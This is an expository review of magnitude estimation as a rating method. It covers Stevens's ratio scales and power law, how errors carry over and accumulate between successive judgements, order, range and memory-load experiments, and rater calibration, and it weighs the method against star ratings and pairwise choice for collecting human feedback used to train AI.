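# The mental effort of magnitude estimation: why ratio ratings are hard to keep consistent, and what this means for human feedback to AI

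## What magnitude estimation asks a rater to do

Magnitude estimation measures how strong or how good something seems to a person. The rater gives each item a positive number, choosing the numbers so that their ratios match the ratios between the impressions, so an item that seems twice as good gets twice the number. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the method in the 1950s for sensations such as loudness. Researchers have since used it for the seriousness of crimes, the usability of software and the relevance of search results. Companies that train AI systems on human judgements could also use it instead of the ratings and either-or choices they mostly collect.

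Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues, in *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, paid workers on a crowdsourcing website 20 cents to judge the relevance of eight news documents. Each worker first practised by assigning numbers to the lengths of three lines, and could continue only if the longer lines got bigger numbers. The worker then read a description of what a searcher wanted to find and answered a multiple-choice question that checked their understanding. The eight documents followed one at a time in random order, each with a box for the number and a larger box for a short reason. Workers could go back, but the researchers asked them to do so only to correct mistakes.

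Workers could use any positive whole number, fraction or decimal. They were to judge each document against the one before, so that a document half as relevant got half the previous number. Suppose a worker gives the first document 20. The second seems half as relevant and gets 10. The third seems three times as relevant as the second and gets 30, and the fourth, which barely touches the subject, gets 3. The first and third numbers imply that the third document is one and a half times as relevant as the first, though the worker never compared the two. By the end of the session, the eight numbers imply a ratio for each of 28 pairs, of which the worker has consciously judged seven.

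### Where the first number comes from

In the session above, workers chose the first number themselves. *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) describes both this version and one in which the experimenter gives an item a number, such as 10, and asks raters to number all later items in proportion. Psychologists call that item the standard and its number the modulus, and the term "reference item" covers both. Panels that judge food and drink use both versions. The international standard for such panels, ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Magnitude estimation method* (2021), allows the person running the test to set the number for the first sample or leave it to the rater.

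A reference item puts all raters on one scale from the start, which makes their numbers easier to compare. But according to earlier work that Maddalena and colleagues cite, it also makes answers cluster and some numbers turn up too often, so they let raters choose their numbers freely. Stevens similarly thought that constraints on the observer in general often cause bias.

The wording of the instructions matters as much as the starting number. In an earlier pilot, Scholer, Maddalena and colleagues (*Magnitudes of Relevance*, 2014) told workers to treat each document individually and not to worry about the numbers they had given to earlier ones. Under these instructions, workers match the size of a number directly to the size of an impression, and the researcher hopes that the ratios come out right. Both procedures count as magnitude estimation, but the pilot's wording requires a rater to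 keep a steady private sense of what a large number is, while the later wording requires a rater to remember the last document and its number.

### Why Stevens wanted ratios

Magnitude estimation came out of a dispute over whether sensations can be measured. According to Miller (1975) in *Stanley Smith Stevens*, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question from 1932 to 1940, using Stevens's early loudness scale as its test case, and could not agree. The sceptics' main objection was that sensations cannot be added the way lengths can be laid end to end. Stevens replied by classifying scales according to which changes to the numbers lose no information. On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. On an interval scale the distances between numbers are also meaningful. On a ratio scale, such as length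 or weight, only the unit can be changed, so "twice as much" has a meaning.

That left the practical problem of getting a ratio scale out of a person. By the early 1950s psychologists had several ways of scaling loudness, and no two gave quite the same result. Stevens settled on magnitude estimation as the simplest and most direct procedure he could think of. When he plotted people's numbers against the physical intensity of the stimulus, he repeatedly found a power law:

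R = K × Sⁿ

Here R is the rater's number, S is the physical intensity, n is an exponent that depends on the kind of sensation, and K is a constant that depends on the units. For loudness, n is about 0.3, so ten times the sound energy (a step of 10 decibels) multiplies the number by 10 to the power 0.3, or about 2. For electric current through the fingers, Stevens put the exponent at about 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong. An older view, proposed by Gustav Fechner in the nineteenth century, held that sensation grows logarithmically, so each doubling of intensity adds the same amount to the sensation.

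Relevance and quality have no physical strength, S, that an instrument could measure. A researcher who collects magnitude estimates of quality therefore cannot plot them against S and has to check them some other way, for instance against expert judgements.

Magnitude estimation was also attractive because its scale has no upper limit. ISO describes how raters using a closed scale, before they know the range of samples, place an early one too near the top and then have to put later samples in the same category even though they can tell them apart. For example, a rater who gives the second item five stars has no higher rating for a far better item that comes later. With free numbers, the rater can write a larger one. However, ISO notes that the method is not the most efficient for small differences between items, which is a drawback when the items are all fairly good.

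### What one answer tells the researcher

The usual alternatives require less of the rater. On a rating scale, the rater picks one of a few ordered options, such as one to five stars. A slider also has fixed endpoints, typically 0 and 100, but allows much finer distinctions. In pairwise choice, the rater picks the better of two items, and in best-worst choice, the rater picks the best and worst items in a small set.

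| Format | The rater's answer | What the researcher learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | Any positive number | How many times better or worse the item seems than another item from the same rater |
| Rating scale | One of a few ordered options | Which band the item falls into for this rater |
| Slider | A point between two fixed ends | Where the item lies between the ends, as this rater imagines them |
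| Pairwise choice | The better of two items | The order of those two items, with no indication of the gap |
| Best-worst choice | The best and the worst of, say, four items | The order of five of the six possible pairs; the middle two remain unordered |

A magnitude estimate is meaningful only in comparison with another. If a rater with no reference item gives the first document a 20, the researcher learns nothing about that document until the rater scores a second one. A rating of four stars out of five has a rough meaning by itself, because the scale has labels and endpoints that every rater can see.

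Stevens classed pairwise choice and rating scales as methods that produce ordinal scales, and magnitude estimation as one that produces ratio scales. He also listed versions of the first two under interval scales, but these require further assumptions. With pairwise choice, the researcher has to collect many answers and use the amount of disagreement to measure distance. If 95 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 55 per cent prefer C to D, the gap between A and B is presumably larger. Stevens thought the usual assumptions behind this step were wrong for sensations that vary in amount, such as loudness.

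Rating scales are assumed to have equal steps. Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, reported that the steps are unequal for sensations of "how much", such as loudness. Plotted against magnitude estimates, category ratings rise steeply at first and then flatten. Stevens's explanation was that people tell weak stimuli apart more easily than strong ones, so they make the lower categories narrow and the upper ones wide. If quality behaves like loudness, the step from four stars to five covers a larger difference in quality than the step from one to two. But the finding that the steps are unequal depends on treating the magnitude estimates as the correct measure, and the curve alone shows only that the two methods disagree.

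Sliders look like a compromise, but it isn't obvious how to treat their numbers. In a pilot by Scholer and colleagues, half of the workers used the open scale and the rest used a version limited to numbers between 0 and 100, with otherwise similar instructions. The researchers doubted that the limited version still gave ratios and analysed the scores with a test based on ranks. Maddalena and colleagues were stricter about an older study in which people had marked relevance on a 77-millimetre line, which they regarded as, in effect, an ordinal scale with 78 levels.

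### Putting different raters on one scale

Raters who choose their own first number may use different scales. If one rater scores four items 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 10, 20, 30 and 40, the ratios are the same, so the two agree completely. Geometric-mean normalisation, which divides each rater's scores by their geometric mean, makes the two sets of scores identical.

The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product. For the first rater that is the fourth root of 24, about 2.21, and for the second it is 22.1. Dividing each rater's numbers by that rater's own geometric mean gives 0.45, 0.90, 1.36 and 1.81 in both cases. Maddalena and colleagues then multiply everything by the geometric mean of all the scores on the topic, which changes the unit but does not change the ratios. In this example that mean is 7.0, so both sets become 3.2, 6.3, 9.5 and 12.6.

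An ordinary average would also work on these tidy numbers, but it works poorly on real ones because a single huge answer can dominate it. In the pilot, the highest number on the open scale was 11,000,000 and the median was 4. The geometric mean becomes zero if any answer is zero. This is a good reason for the instructions to ban zeros, although the ban leaves the rater with no natural answer for a document that is entirely off the subject.

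Normalisation multiplies all of a rater's numbers by one factor, on the assumption that raters saw items of similar quality. If one person's eight documents were all excellent and another's all poor, it would remove a real difference. Maddalena and colleagues guarded against this by including in every set one document that experts had marked highly relevant and one they had marked not relevant. Normalisation also leaves the ratios between a rater's scores unchanged. If one rater scores four items 1, 4, 9 and 16, the top score is still sixteen times the bottom one after normalisation, even if other raters' top scores for those items are only four times their bottom ones.

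The most awkward case is a scale that shifts during the session. Suppose a rater judges eight documents, and the last four match the first four in quality, in the same order. The rater writes 10, 20, 30, 40, then loses track of the scale and writes 20, 40, 60, 80. Dividing each rating by the geometric mean of all eight, 31.3, gives the third document 0.96 and the seventh 1.92, although they deserve the same score. The rater's calibration, meaning what each number stands for, changed halfway, and no single factor can correct that. Random order helps when many people judge each document, because the shifts then affect different documents for different people, but it doesn't correct one rater's scores.

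### Effort and consistency

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on attention and on working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a few seconds. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from other signs, of which time is the easiest to measure. One research question in *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), for example, is whether raters need extra time to adapt to magnitude estimation on their first documents. Time is an imprecise measure, though, because raters may spend most of it reading. Yang, in *Improving the Reliability and Robustness of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, recorded the average length of the documents as well as the speed of the workers, and any comparison of rating formats needs both. Errors are another sign of load when the right answers are known.

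A more direct method is to add a second task. Raters keep a string of digits in mind, or press a key at every tone, while judging the items. The worse they do on the second task, the more capacity the judging takes up. Raters can also fill in a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, rating the mental demand, effort and frustration of what they have just done. Yang recorded which method workers preferred, but a preference is weak evidence of load, since people can dislike a task because it is dull.

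Inconsistent answers are often the reason for suspecting a high load, and the word "inconsistent" covers three different things.

Repeat consistency is how closely a rater's scores agree when they rate the same item twice. ISO includes a test of it in panel training. Trainees estimate the areas of 18 circles, triangles and squares, and two of the squares are identical, 11.1 centimetres on each side. A trainee who gives one of them 60 and the other 90 is not rating consistently. The test is harder to run with documents, because raters may recognise the text and recall their earlier number.

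Inter-rater agreement is how far different raters give the same answer to the same item. For magnitude estimates, it depends heavily on whether one compares raw numbers, ratios or order. The raters who wrote 1 to 4 and 10 to 40 disagree on every raw number but agree perfectly after normalisation. The rater who wrote 1, 4, 9, 16 agrees with both of them on the order but with neither on the ratios. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean careless work. Maddalena and colleagues concluded from their crowdsourced scores that people differ in how steeply relevance rises for them.

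Coherence concerns whether one rater's answers are consistent with each other. In pairwise choice, a failure is easy to see because the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and then C to A. Magnitude estimation hides such failures because any three positive numbers imply consistent ratios. If a rater gives A 60, B 20 and C 10, then A is six times C by arithmetic, whatever the rater would have answered when comparing A and C directly. Detecting an inconsistency takes additional judgements, and Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) ran such experiments on loudness to test whether the numbers are true ratios.

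## Why the task draws on memory and a self-made scale

Suppose a worker has just given a news document the number 20 and opens the next one. Rating this one takes the worker six steps. They read the document and form an impression of its relevance, then recall their impression of the previous document and the number they gave it. They judge the new document to be one and a half times as relevant, multiply 20 by one and a half, and choose 30.

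Some of these steps are harder than others. A number such as 20 is easy to remember, but an impression of relevance can fade while the rater reads several hundred new words. Multiplying 20 is easier than multiplying 17, which gives raters a reason to prefer convenient numbers. Raters also have to plan ahead when choosing a number, because if they start too low, they may run out of room for lower ratings.

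In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) had 600 crowd workers rate ten paintings by magnitude estimation with positive whole numbers, with one to five stars, and by choosing between every possible pair. Many commented that the scale for magnitude estimation was hard to choose and adjust because they had to remember all their earlier ratings. Since ratings had to be positive whole numbers, a worker who rated the first painting 2 had only 1 left for every worse painting.

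Instructions to treat each item separately, like those in the pilot by Scholer and colleagues, seem to remove the need for recall and multiplication. DeCarlo and Cross (1990), in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*, argue that such judgements are still relative because the rater compares each item with a stable frame of reference, which could be one remembered item and its number, or the largest and smallest items so far. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, reported evidence against the claim that these "absolute" instructions keep context from affecting judgements of area.

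### What stars and pairwise choices leave out

| Step | Magnitude estimation | Star rating | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in the item | One new item | One new item | Two items |
| Recall an earlier item | The last one, or a reference item | Examples of what each star means | Not needed if both items are in view |
| Recall its number | Yes | The stars those examples received | No |
| Compare | How many times better? | Better or worse than the examples? | Which is better? |
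| Multiply | Yes | No | No |
| Choose an answer | Any positive number | One of five | One of two |

Star ratings still rely on memory, even though they don't require ratios or arithmetic. Petrov and Anderson modelled how people rate things on a closed scale in *The Dynamics of Scaling* (2005). In their model, people store a typical example, or anchor, for each category. They recall an anchor that roughly matches a new item, then correct the answer up or down. For example, a line might look like a 7, then seem too short and get a 6. Each answer also shifts the anchor slightly towards the new item. When people aren't told the right answers, the whole scale grows from a single, arbitrarily placed anchor.

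Star ratings need calibration too, and raters calibrate them differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. The strictest annotator's average was 2.30 and the most generous one's was 3.65. One annotator used the extreme scores, 1 and 5, for 10 per cent of items, while another used them for 81 per cent. Taste may explain part of the gap in the averages, but two people who differ that much in their use of the extremes are almost certainly using the scale differently. Ward (1990) notes that judgements on closed category scales depend on earlier trials, much as magnitude estimates do.

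A pairwise choice removes the most work for the rater, who sees both items and has no number to recall or scale to hold steady. Experiments on naming items by number suggest that this should help. Stewart, Brown and Chater review them in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, and find that people do badly even when they can perfectly tell apart any two neighbouring items in the set. For loudness, the limit is about 2.2 bits of information, equivalent to naming between four and five levels without error.

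A pairwise choice requires the rater to take in two items to give one answer. How much extra work this takes depends on what the items share. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge how well captions described images. Comparing captions for different images meant looking at two images and reading two captions, while comparing two captions for the same image doubled only the reading. Two long texts may not fit on one screen, and then the rater has to remember the first while reading the second, or go back to it. A tie option also brings back a little calibration, since raters must decide how small a difference counts as none. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some annotators never declared a tie, while others declared one in up to a quarter of their comparisons.

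### The response-ratio model

In 1974 the psychologists R. Duncan Luce and David Green proposed a model of the comparison with the previous item:

Rₜ / Rₜ₋₁ = C × Ψₜ / Ψ\*ₜ₋₁

Rₜ is the number the rater gives to the item in position t, and Rₜ₋₁ is the number for the item before it. Ψₜ is the strength of the impression the current item makes. Ψ\*ₜ₋₁ is the impression of the previous item as the rater represents it when making the comparison. C is a constant that equals 1 if the rater's numbers reproduce the ratios faithfully. Stevens found that a 10-decibel increase roughly doubles the number people give for loudness, so a tone 10 decibels louder than the last should get about twice the last number, whatever that number was.

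Suppose memory is perfect, so the remembered impression (marked by the asterisk) equals the original, and C is 1. The second number is then the first multiplied by Ψ₂/Ψ₁, and the third is the second multiplied by Ψ₃/Ψ₂. Combining these cancels Ψ₂ and leaves R₃ = R₁ × Ψ₃/Ψ₁. A perfect rater therefore writes the same numbers as someone who compares every item directly with the first. The order of the items matters only when an error enters between one item and the next. Luce and Green attribute the error to the remembered impression. DeCarlo and Cross point out that ordinary errors of judgement are enough, because a mistake in the second number carries into the third and then the fourth.

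### How errors add up

As an illustration, suppose a rater judges eight items, each only against the one before. Every judgement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15 in natural-log units, so a typical error makes a number about 16 per cent too high or 14 per cent too low.

Comparing the first item with the eighth involves seven such links. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total error is 0.15 × √7 ≈ 0.40, or a factor of about 1.5. If the eighth item is twice as good as the first, about two-thirds of raters would give the two items ratings with a ratio between 1.3 and 3.

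If a reference item stays on the screen and the rater judges every item against it, the first and eighth items are each one link away from the reference. The ratio between them then contains two errors instead of seven. The standard deviation falls to 0.15 × √2 ≈ 0.21, a factor of about 1.24, and two-thirds of raters would put the ratio between 1.6 and 2.5.

The chain is better than the reference item for comparing neighbouring items, because they are one link apart in the chain but two links apart through the reference. Of the 28 pairs among eight items, the chain is better for seven, the reference is better for 15, and the methods tie for six.

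All this assumes that every comparison is equally hard, which is probably false. In *Variability of magnitude estimates*, Green and Luce (1974) had six people judge the loudness of tones and measured how much the ratio between successive ratings varied. The standard deviation was about a tenth of the average ratio when the two tones were identical, and about three-tenths when they were 20 decibels or more apart. These fractions are close to errors in natural-log units, so 0.15 is plausible but towards the low end. Green and Luce also left out answers more than five times too high or too low, so their figures somewhat understate the variation. They acknowledge that a preference for round numbers could partly explain the low value for similar tones.

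A reference item can make comparisons less accurate when errors are larger between items that differ more in quality. Suppose the eight items are closely matched and the reference is far worse than all of them. If the error is 0.1 for near comparisons and 0.3 for distant ones, the total error through the chain is 0.1 × √7 ≈ 0.26, a factor of 1.3. The total error through the reference is 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42, a factor of 1.5. Using a reference from the middle of the quality range, or both a good one and a poor one, should reduce the problem.

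A reference also helps only if raters consult it. In another of Green and Luce's experiments, listeners could replay the reference tone whenever they liked, and did so on about one trial in seven. They presumably worked from memory on the rest.

The chain calculation also assumes that raters use nothing but the last item. DeCarlo and Cross propose instead that each number depends partly on the last item and partly on a fixed reference, which the rater may simply carry in memory. In their model, a fraction λ of each error passes to the next number:

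eₜ = λ × eₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here eₜ is the total error in the number at position t, in log units, and uₜ is the new error the rater makes on that item. When λ is 1, errors accumulate as in the chain, and when λ is 0, none carries over. In their loudness experiment, the same eight people worked under two sets of instructions, and neither set produced either extreme. λ averaged 0.56 when they were told to use only the last tone and 0.28 when they were told to use only one fixed reference. With new errors of 0.15, the ratio between the ratings of two items seven places apart in a long session would typically be off by a factor of about 1.29 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. Both are much closer to the figure for a visible reference item than to the chain's 1.5.

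The chain is therefore a worst case. In 1977, Luce and Green, working with Jesteadt, rejected the original form of their own model because the previous number had at most half the influence the model required. DeCarlo and Cross add that λ need not measure a deliberate comparison. Errors would also carry over if the rater's attention wandered or a remembered reference shifted slowly during the session.

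In Stewart and colleagues' own model, by contrast, people use no long-term memory of magnitudes and judge each item only against the one before. But the model describes tasks in which people learn the right answer after every item, which keeps an error from carrying over into later judgments. People rating relevance or quality usually get no such correction.

### What experiments can check

If raters work in roughly this way, an item's number should depend on what came before it. If a rater gives one item a number that is 20 per cent too high, the next number will also be about 20 per cent too high in a pure chain, and about 10 per cent too high if λ is 0.5. Judgements of quantity fit this pattern. In *Cross-dimension serial dependence effects between numerosity and duration*, people estimated a display of 16 dots as more numerous when the previous display had contained more dots, and their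 previous answer affected the estimate more than the previous display did. However, an unsure rater who stays near the last number would produce a similar effect without judging any ratio, so experiments have to separate the two explanations, as DeCarlo and Cross tried to do.

A rater's scale should also drift. In a pure chain, the standard deviation of the random error keeps growing, doubling between the 25th link and the 100th. With λ at 0.56, it levels off at about 1.2 times the error of a single judgement. A steady rise or fall would instead come from a constant C that differs from 1. If C is 1.02, the ratings rise by 2 per cent per item, which is barely noticeable over eight documents but multiplies them by about seven over a hundred. Long sessions are therefore a much better test for drift than short ones.

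Raters who choose their own numbers are likely to prefer familiar ones. Baird, Lewis and Romer, in *Relative frequencies of numerical responses in ratio estimation*, counted the answers in several experiments on length, area and distance. People mostly used multiples of 5 and 10 below 100, and multiples of 50 and 100 above it. When the experimenter assigned a number to a reference item, that number was the most common answer for length and area. The preference for round numbers remained when there was no reference item.

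Rounding 35 down to 30 is an error of 0.15 in log units, as large as a link in the example above. Baird and colleagues calculated that rounding hardly shifts an average once the underlying answers vary by more than half a rounding step. Rounding should therefore distort results most when a researcher has only one or two ratings per item.

Finally, anything that makes earlier items harder to remember should make the ratings worse, whether a long gap, a long document or a string of digits to keep in mind. Raters may also rely more on the previous trial. In *Auditory Rate Perception Displays a Positive Serial Dependence*, listeners' judgements of how fast sounds repeated shifted more towards the previous trial when they had to remember the rate for longer. By the step analysis, extra memory load should hurt magnitude estimation without a reference item most, and pairwise choice least, provided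 both items stay in view. If load hurt all the formats equally, the extra recall and arithmetic in magnitude estimation could not explain its inconsistency.

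## Laboratory experiments on order, range and memory load

If an experimenter plays the same 70-decibel tone twenty times and a listener's numbers for it range from 8 to 20, the variation must come from the listener or the procedure, because the tone hasn't changed. Documents don't allow this check, so most of what psychologists know about errors in magnitude estimation comes from tones, lines, shapes and groups of dots.

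### Carry-over from the previous item

In *Sequential Effects in Judgments of Loudness* (Jesteadt, Luce and Green, 1977), four people gave numbers to the loudness of 27 tones between 36 and 88 decibels, up to 900 times a day. The strength of the current tone explained about 77 per cent of the variation in the numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale. The previous answer explained about a quarter of the remaining variation, raising the total to about 83 per cent. Adding the answer before that raised it by only 0.2 of a percentage point.

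Jesteadt and colleagues also estimated how strongly one answer affects the next. If a listener gave the previous tone a number 20 per cent higher than usual, the next number was typically about 7 per cent higher. Earlier researchers had reported effects reaching back five items, with answers drawn towards the previous item and pushed away from those before it. Jesteadt and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data when they averaged it in the same way. They argued that the apparent effect of earlier items comes from the averaging, because an item two places back affects the previous answer, which then affects the current one. Stewart and colleagues still treat the push away from earlier items as a real effect that any theory must explain. On either view, the previous item has the largest influence.

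Jesteadt and colleagues also found a way to remove the carry-over. The same listeners rated tones in pairs, and between pairs they heard five random tones that they did not rate. Ratings within a pair remained correlated, but they no longer depended on the previous pair. Because the method was inefficient and hard on the listeners, the researchers preferred to collect ordinary ratings and correct statistically for the effect of the previous trial.

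In DeCarlo and Cross's loudness experiment, telling listeners to judge each tone against the last one increased the carry-over and made individual answers less dependable. The strength of the tone explained an average of 83 per cent of the variation in a listener's numbers with a fixed reference, but 69 per cent when the listener used the last tone, and the figure was lower with the last tone for all eight listeners. The average curve relating numbers to loudness hardly changed. Having people compare each tone with the last therefore does little harm if a researcher wants only that curve, but a good deal if the researcher needs a dependable score for each item.

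DeCarlo and Cross then had eight people answer by adjusting the length of a line instead of giving a number. They again found more carry-over when people judged each tone against the previous one, so a preference for certain numbers cannot fully explain it. In a classroom version, 18 students judged the areas of circles. The half who judged each circle against a middle-sized one showed no carry-over, while the half who judged it against the previous circle did. DeCarlo and Cross could not tell whether the reference circle made the difference or whether people remember circles better than sounds. The result favours using a reference item, but the sample is small.

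The carry-over is also stronger when successive tones are similar, and close to zero when they are far apart. So raters who judge closely matched items may be especially prone to it.

### Why people lean on the last item

People may judge an item against the previous one because they have no better reference. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people identified lines by length. Their answers moved further towards the previous line when the lines were dimmer and shown more briefly. People also identified tones better when each tone was close in loudness to the one before, which fits the idea that they judge the difference between consecutive items.

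Other evidence counts against the idea. Brown, Marley and Lacouture found that people were more accurate after large jumps between items, and argued that the model by Stewart and colleagues could not predict this without getting other results wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement when fitted to individual trials, although it underestimates the size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (2016) presented two more experiments as evidence against the model. The dispute is about tasks in which people name items from a fixed set, and magnitude estimation may not work the same way.

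Vision researchers call the pull towards the previous item "serial dependence", and recent work has tested which tasks produce it. *Serial dependence is a decision-level process, not a perceptual one* compared four tasks in which people judged the number of objects in a display or the value of coins. In two of the tasks, people estimated an amount, with or without feedback. In the other two, they chose between two displays, shown one after the other or side by side. For number, the pull appeared in every task except the side-by-side choice, and it was much stronger in estimation than in choice. For coin value, it appeared only when people estimated.

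One would expect this pattern if raters do not need to use memory when choosing between two items they can both see. However, the experiment tested only quick judgements of dots and coins, not of long texts.

Other recent experiments suggest that tired eyes or ears do not cause the pull. Hashimoto and Makioka, in *Cross-modal serial dependence emerges in sequential numerosity comparison task*, found that it crosses between hearing and vision when people compare numbers of things. In *Cross-dimension serial dependence effects between numerosity and duration*, how long one display lasted affected how many dots people reported in the next. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct serial dependence between small and large numerosity processing*, found that the pull occurred for large groups of objects, which people have to estimate, whether the current group was smaller or larger than the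 last, but for small groups, which people can count at a glance, only when the current group was smaller.

### The first items set the range

A rater who has not seen the whole set has to guess how good the best item will be and how bad the worst will be. In 1980 the psychologists Zwislocki and Goodman argued that this guess need not matter, because the numbers will not depend on which items came first if people match each number directly to their impression of the item and ignore their earlier answers.

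Foley and colleagues tested this with white triangles projected on a screen. In one experiment, 20 students received instructions that closely followed the recommended procedure, including advice not to worry about earlier numbers. One group saw five small triangles of 1.5 to 24 square centimetres, then five large ones of 768 to 12,288. The other group saw the same triangles with the large ones first. The average number (geometric mean) that students gave the large triangles was about 54 in the first group and 14 in the second. For the small triangles, the averages were about 1.2 and 0.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

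Across the 20 slides that Foley and colleagues compared, the group that began with small triangles gave numbers about 2.3 times as large as the group that began with large ones, and the gap persisted as the session went on. The researchers think that people have a rough range of numbers in mind and start near its middle to leave room on both sides. The first triangle then gets a middling number whether it is small or large, and the later ratings have to fit around it.

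Geometric-mean normalisation removes a difference of this kind if it is the same for every item, but here it was not. Students who began with the small triangles gave the large ones numbers about 46 times as big as those for the small ones. For students who began with the large triangles, the ratio was about 20. The order of the items had changed the ratios, which magnitude estimation is supposed to measure.

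The wording of the instructions made little difference. In an earlier experiment, 40 students could give whatever number seemed appropriate, and those who saw smaller triangles first again gave higher numbers, by a factor of about 3.4. Foley and colleagues also re-examined the graphs that Zwislocki and Goodman had published in support of their method. In those graphs, the average number for an 80-decibel sound ranged from about 17 to about 80, depending on which sound people had heard first. Zwislocki defended the method by arguing that a scale exists if it can be shown to hold under one set of conditions, even if it fails under others. That may settle whether such a scale is possible in principle, but it is little help to someone collecting ratings, because raters have to see the items in some order and may well start with an unusual one.

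Foley and colleagues nevertheless advise against a reference item, because earlier research had found that it distorts the curve relating numbers to sensations. Their advice addresses a different concern from the circles experiment by DeCarlo and Cross, with which it seems to conflict. A psychologist who wants the true shape of the loudness curve cannot accept a distortion, even one that all listeners share, but someone ranking several hundred documents probably can if it makes different raters' numbers more comparable.

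### The ends of a range are easier to judge

People do better when they can see the whole range. In *Observers Efficiently Extract the Minimal and Maximal Element in Perceptual Magnitude Sets* (Odic, Knowlton and colleagues, 2024), students saw five coloured lines for two seconds and had to name the colour of, say, the longest or the second longest. They were fastest and most accurate for the longest and shortest lines, and did worse towards the middle. The same was true for circle sizes and numbers of dots.

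In another of the six experiments, people saw seven, nine or eleven lines. As the number of lines grew, accuracy for the longest and shortest lines stayed about the same, while accuracy for the middle line fell. If people had found the longest line by comparing lines one after another, adding lines should have made it harder to find. Odic and colleagues conclude that people register the two ends of a range first and place everything else between them.

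Their participants saw all the lines at once, whereas a rater who judges one document at a time does not know where the ends of the range are. Stewart and colleagues report a similar advantage for items at the ends when people identify items one by one, but this is partly because those items have neighbours on only one side, so there are fewer ways to get them wrong.

These experiments give a reason to show raters a very poor and a very good example before they choose their first number. They also give a reason to use best-worst choice, because raters then don't have to order the middle items, which are hard to judge. Both suggestions assume that quality behaves like length, which may not hold, since a rater needs more than two seconds to tell which of four essays is best.

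### A second task that uses up memory

Carry-over and range effects fit the view that magnitude estimation strains memory, but neither shows that memory is the cause. A direct test has to vary memory load and hold everything else constant. Allred, Crawford and colleagues (2015) did this for judgments of line length in *Working memory and spatial judgments*, and their experiments are the most direct causal evidence in this area.

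At the start of each trial, participants were given a two- or six-digit number to remember. They then saw a line for 1.5 seconds, followed by a blank screen for the same time. A second line appeared, and they used the mouse buttons to adjust it to match the first from memory, then typed in the number. Each participant did 90 trials, half with two digits and half with six, on lines of nine lengths from 96 to 352 pixels.

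The six-digit task was harder, as intended. Participants recalled the digits correctly on 79 per cent of trials, against 91 per cent with two digits. Their lines were also less accurate, with the average error rising from 25 pixels to 30. Allred and colleagues repeated the experiment with letters instead of digits, and again with light and heavy loads in strict alternation so that participants could predict the load. Across the three experiments, with about a hundred participants in total, the heavier load increased the average error by 15 to 18 per cent.

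The errors were also biased towards the average. People tend to remember short lines as longer than they were and long lines as shorter, which psychologists call central-tendency bias. In the first experiment, each extra 100 pixels of true length added about 95 pixels to the line that people produced under light load, but only about 84 under heavy load.

For ratings, a bias like this is worse than random error, because random errors partly cancel out when several people rate an item, while a pull towards the average shifts all their ratings in the same direction. The pull also shrinks ratios. The longest line in the experiment was 3.7 times as long as the shortest. If people reproduce the average line correctly, the slopes above imply that they reproduce the longest and shortest lines with a ratio of about 3.4 under the light load and 2.8 under the heavy one.

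In magnitude estimation, the same bias could produce carry-over. Suppose a rater gives an excellent document 40 but, after reading the next one, remembers the first as somewhat less good, as if it deserved 35. The rater still remembers the number 40. If the second document is just as good as the first, it seems about 1.14 times better and gets a 46. After a very poor document, the error would go the other way.

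The usual explanation for the bias is that people combine a blurred memory of one item with what they know about the whole set. The more blurred the memory, the more they rely on the set, which on average makes their answers more accurate. In *Spatial Working Memory Capacity Predicts Bias in Estimates of Location*, Crawford, Landy and Salthouse reanalysed data from a large study of ageing and found that people with a smaller working memory showed more bias when they recalled locations. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the digit experiments.

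Biased estimates may have a simpler explanation than a pull towards an average. In *What do biased estimates tell us about cognitive processing*, adults and children aged 7 to 10 reproduced positions along a line under time pressure. A model in which people estimate each position as a proportion of the whole accounted well for their errors. A heavier memory load also doesn't always make performance worse. Allred and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with a heavy visual memory load did better on a visual memory task than people with a light one.

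Reproducing a line is also very different from rating a text. The participants gave no numbers and judged no ratios, and they all used the same response method. The experiments show that memory load biases simple judgements of size, but they cannot test the prediction, made by counting the steps in each task, that it hurts magnitude estimation more than star ratings or pairwise choices. A test would have to give the same memory load to people using different rating formats.

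The adjustable line started at a random length, and people's final answers stayed too close to that length under both loads. A slider whose handle starts in the middle could well keep ratings too close to the middle.

### Teaching everyone the same scale

Even without order effects, people use numbers very differently. In the experiment by DeCarlo and Cross, all eight listeners had the same instructions and a fixed reference. When one tone was 20 decibels louder than another, one listener gave it a number about 2.6 times as high, and another gave it a number about 9.6 times as high. West and two colleagues (2000) noted in *Constrained scaling* that the exponent of the power law is often three times as large for one person as for another in the same experiment, and sometimes six times. People with normal hearing are unlikely to differ that much in what they hear, so much of the gap presumably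 comes from how they turn an impression into a number.

West and colleagues tried to remove it by training, with a method called constrained scaling. The listener hears a tone, gives a number, and then sees the number that the experimenter's scale assigns to that tone. Once the listener has learned the scale through practice, the experimenter alternates these training tones with other stimuli, such as a very low tone or a yellow-green light, which the listener rates on the same scale without feedback. The continued training tones are meant to stop the scale from drifting.

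In seven experiments, West and colleagues trained people on scales with exponents of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.90. On these scales, a tone 20 decibels louder should get a number about four, two or eight times as high, respectively. The 0.60 scale is close to what untrained people give on average, while the 0.30 scale is deliberately too flat and the 0.90 scale too steep. After training, people differed substantially less from one another when they judged new stimuli.

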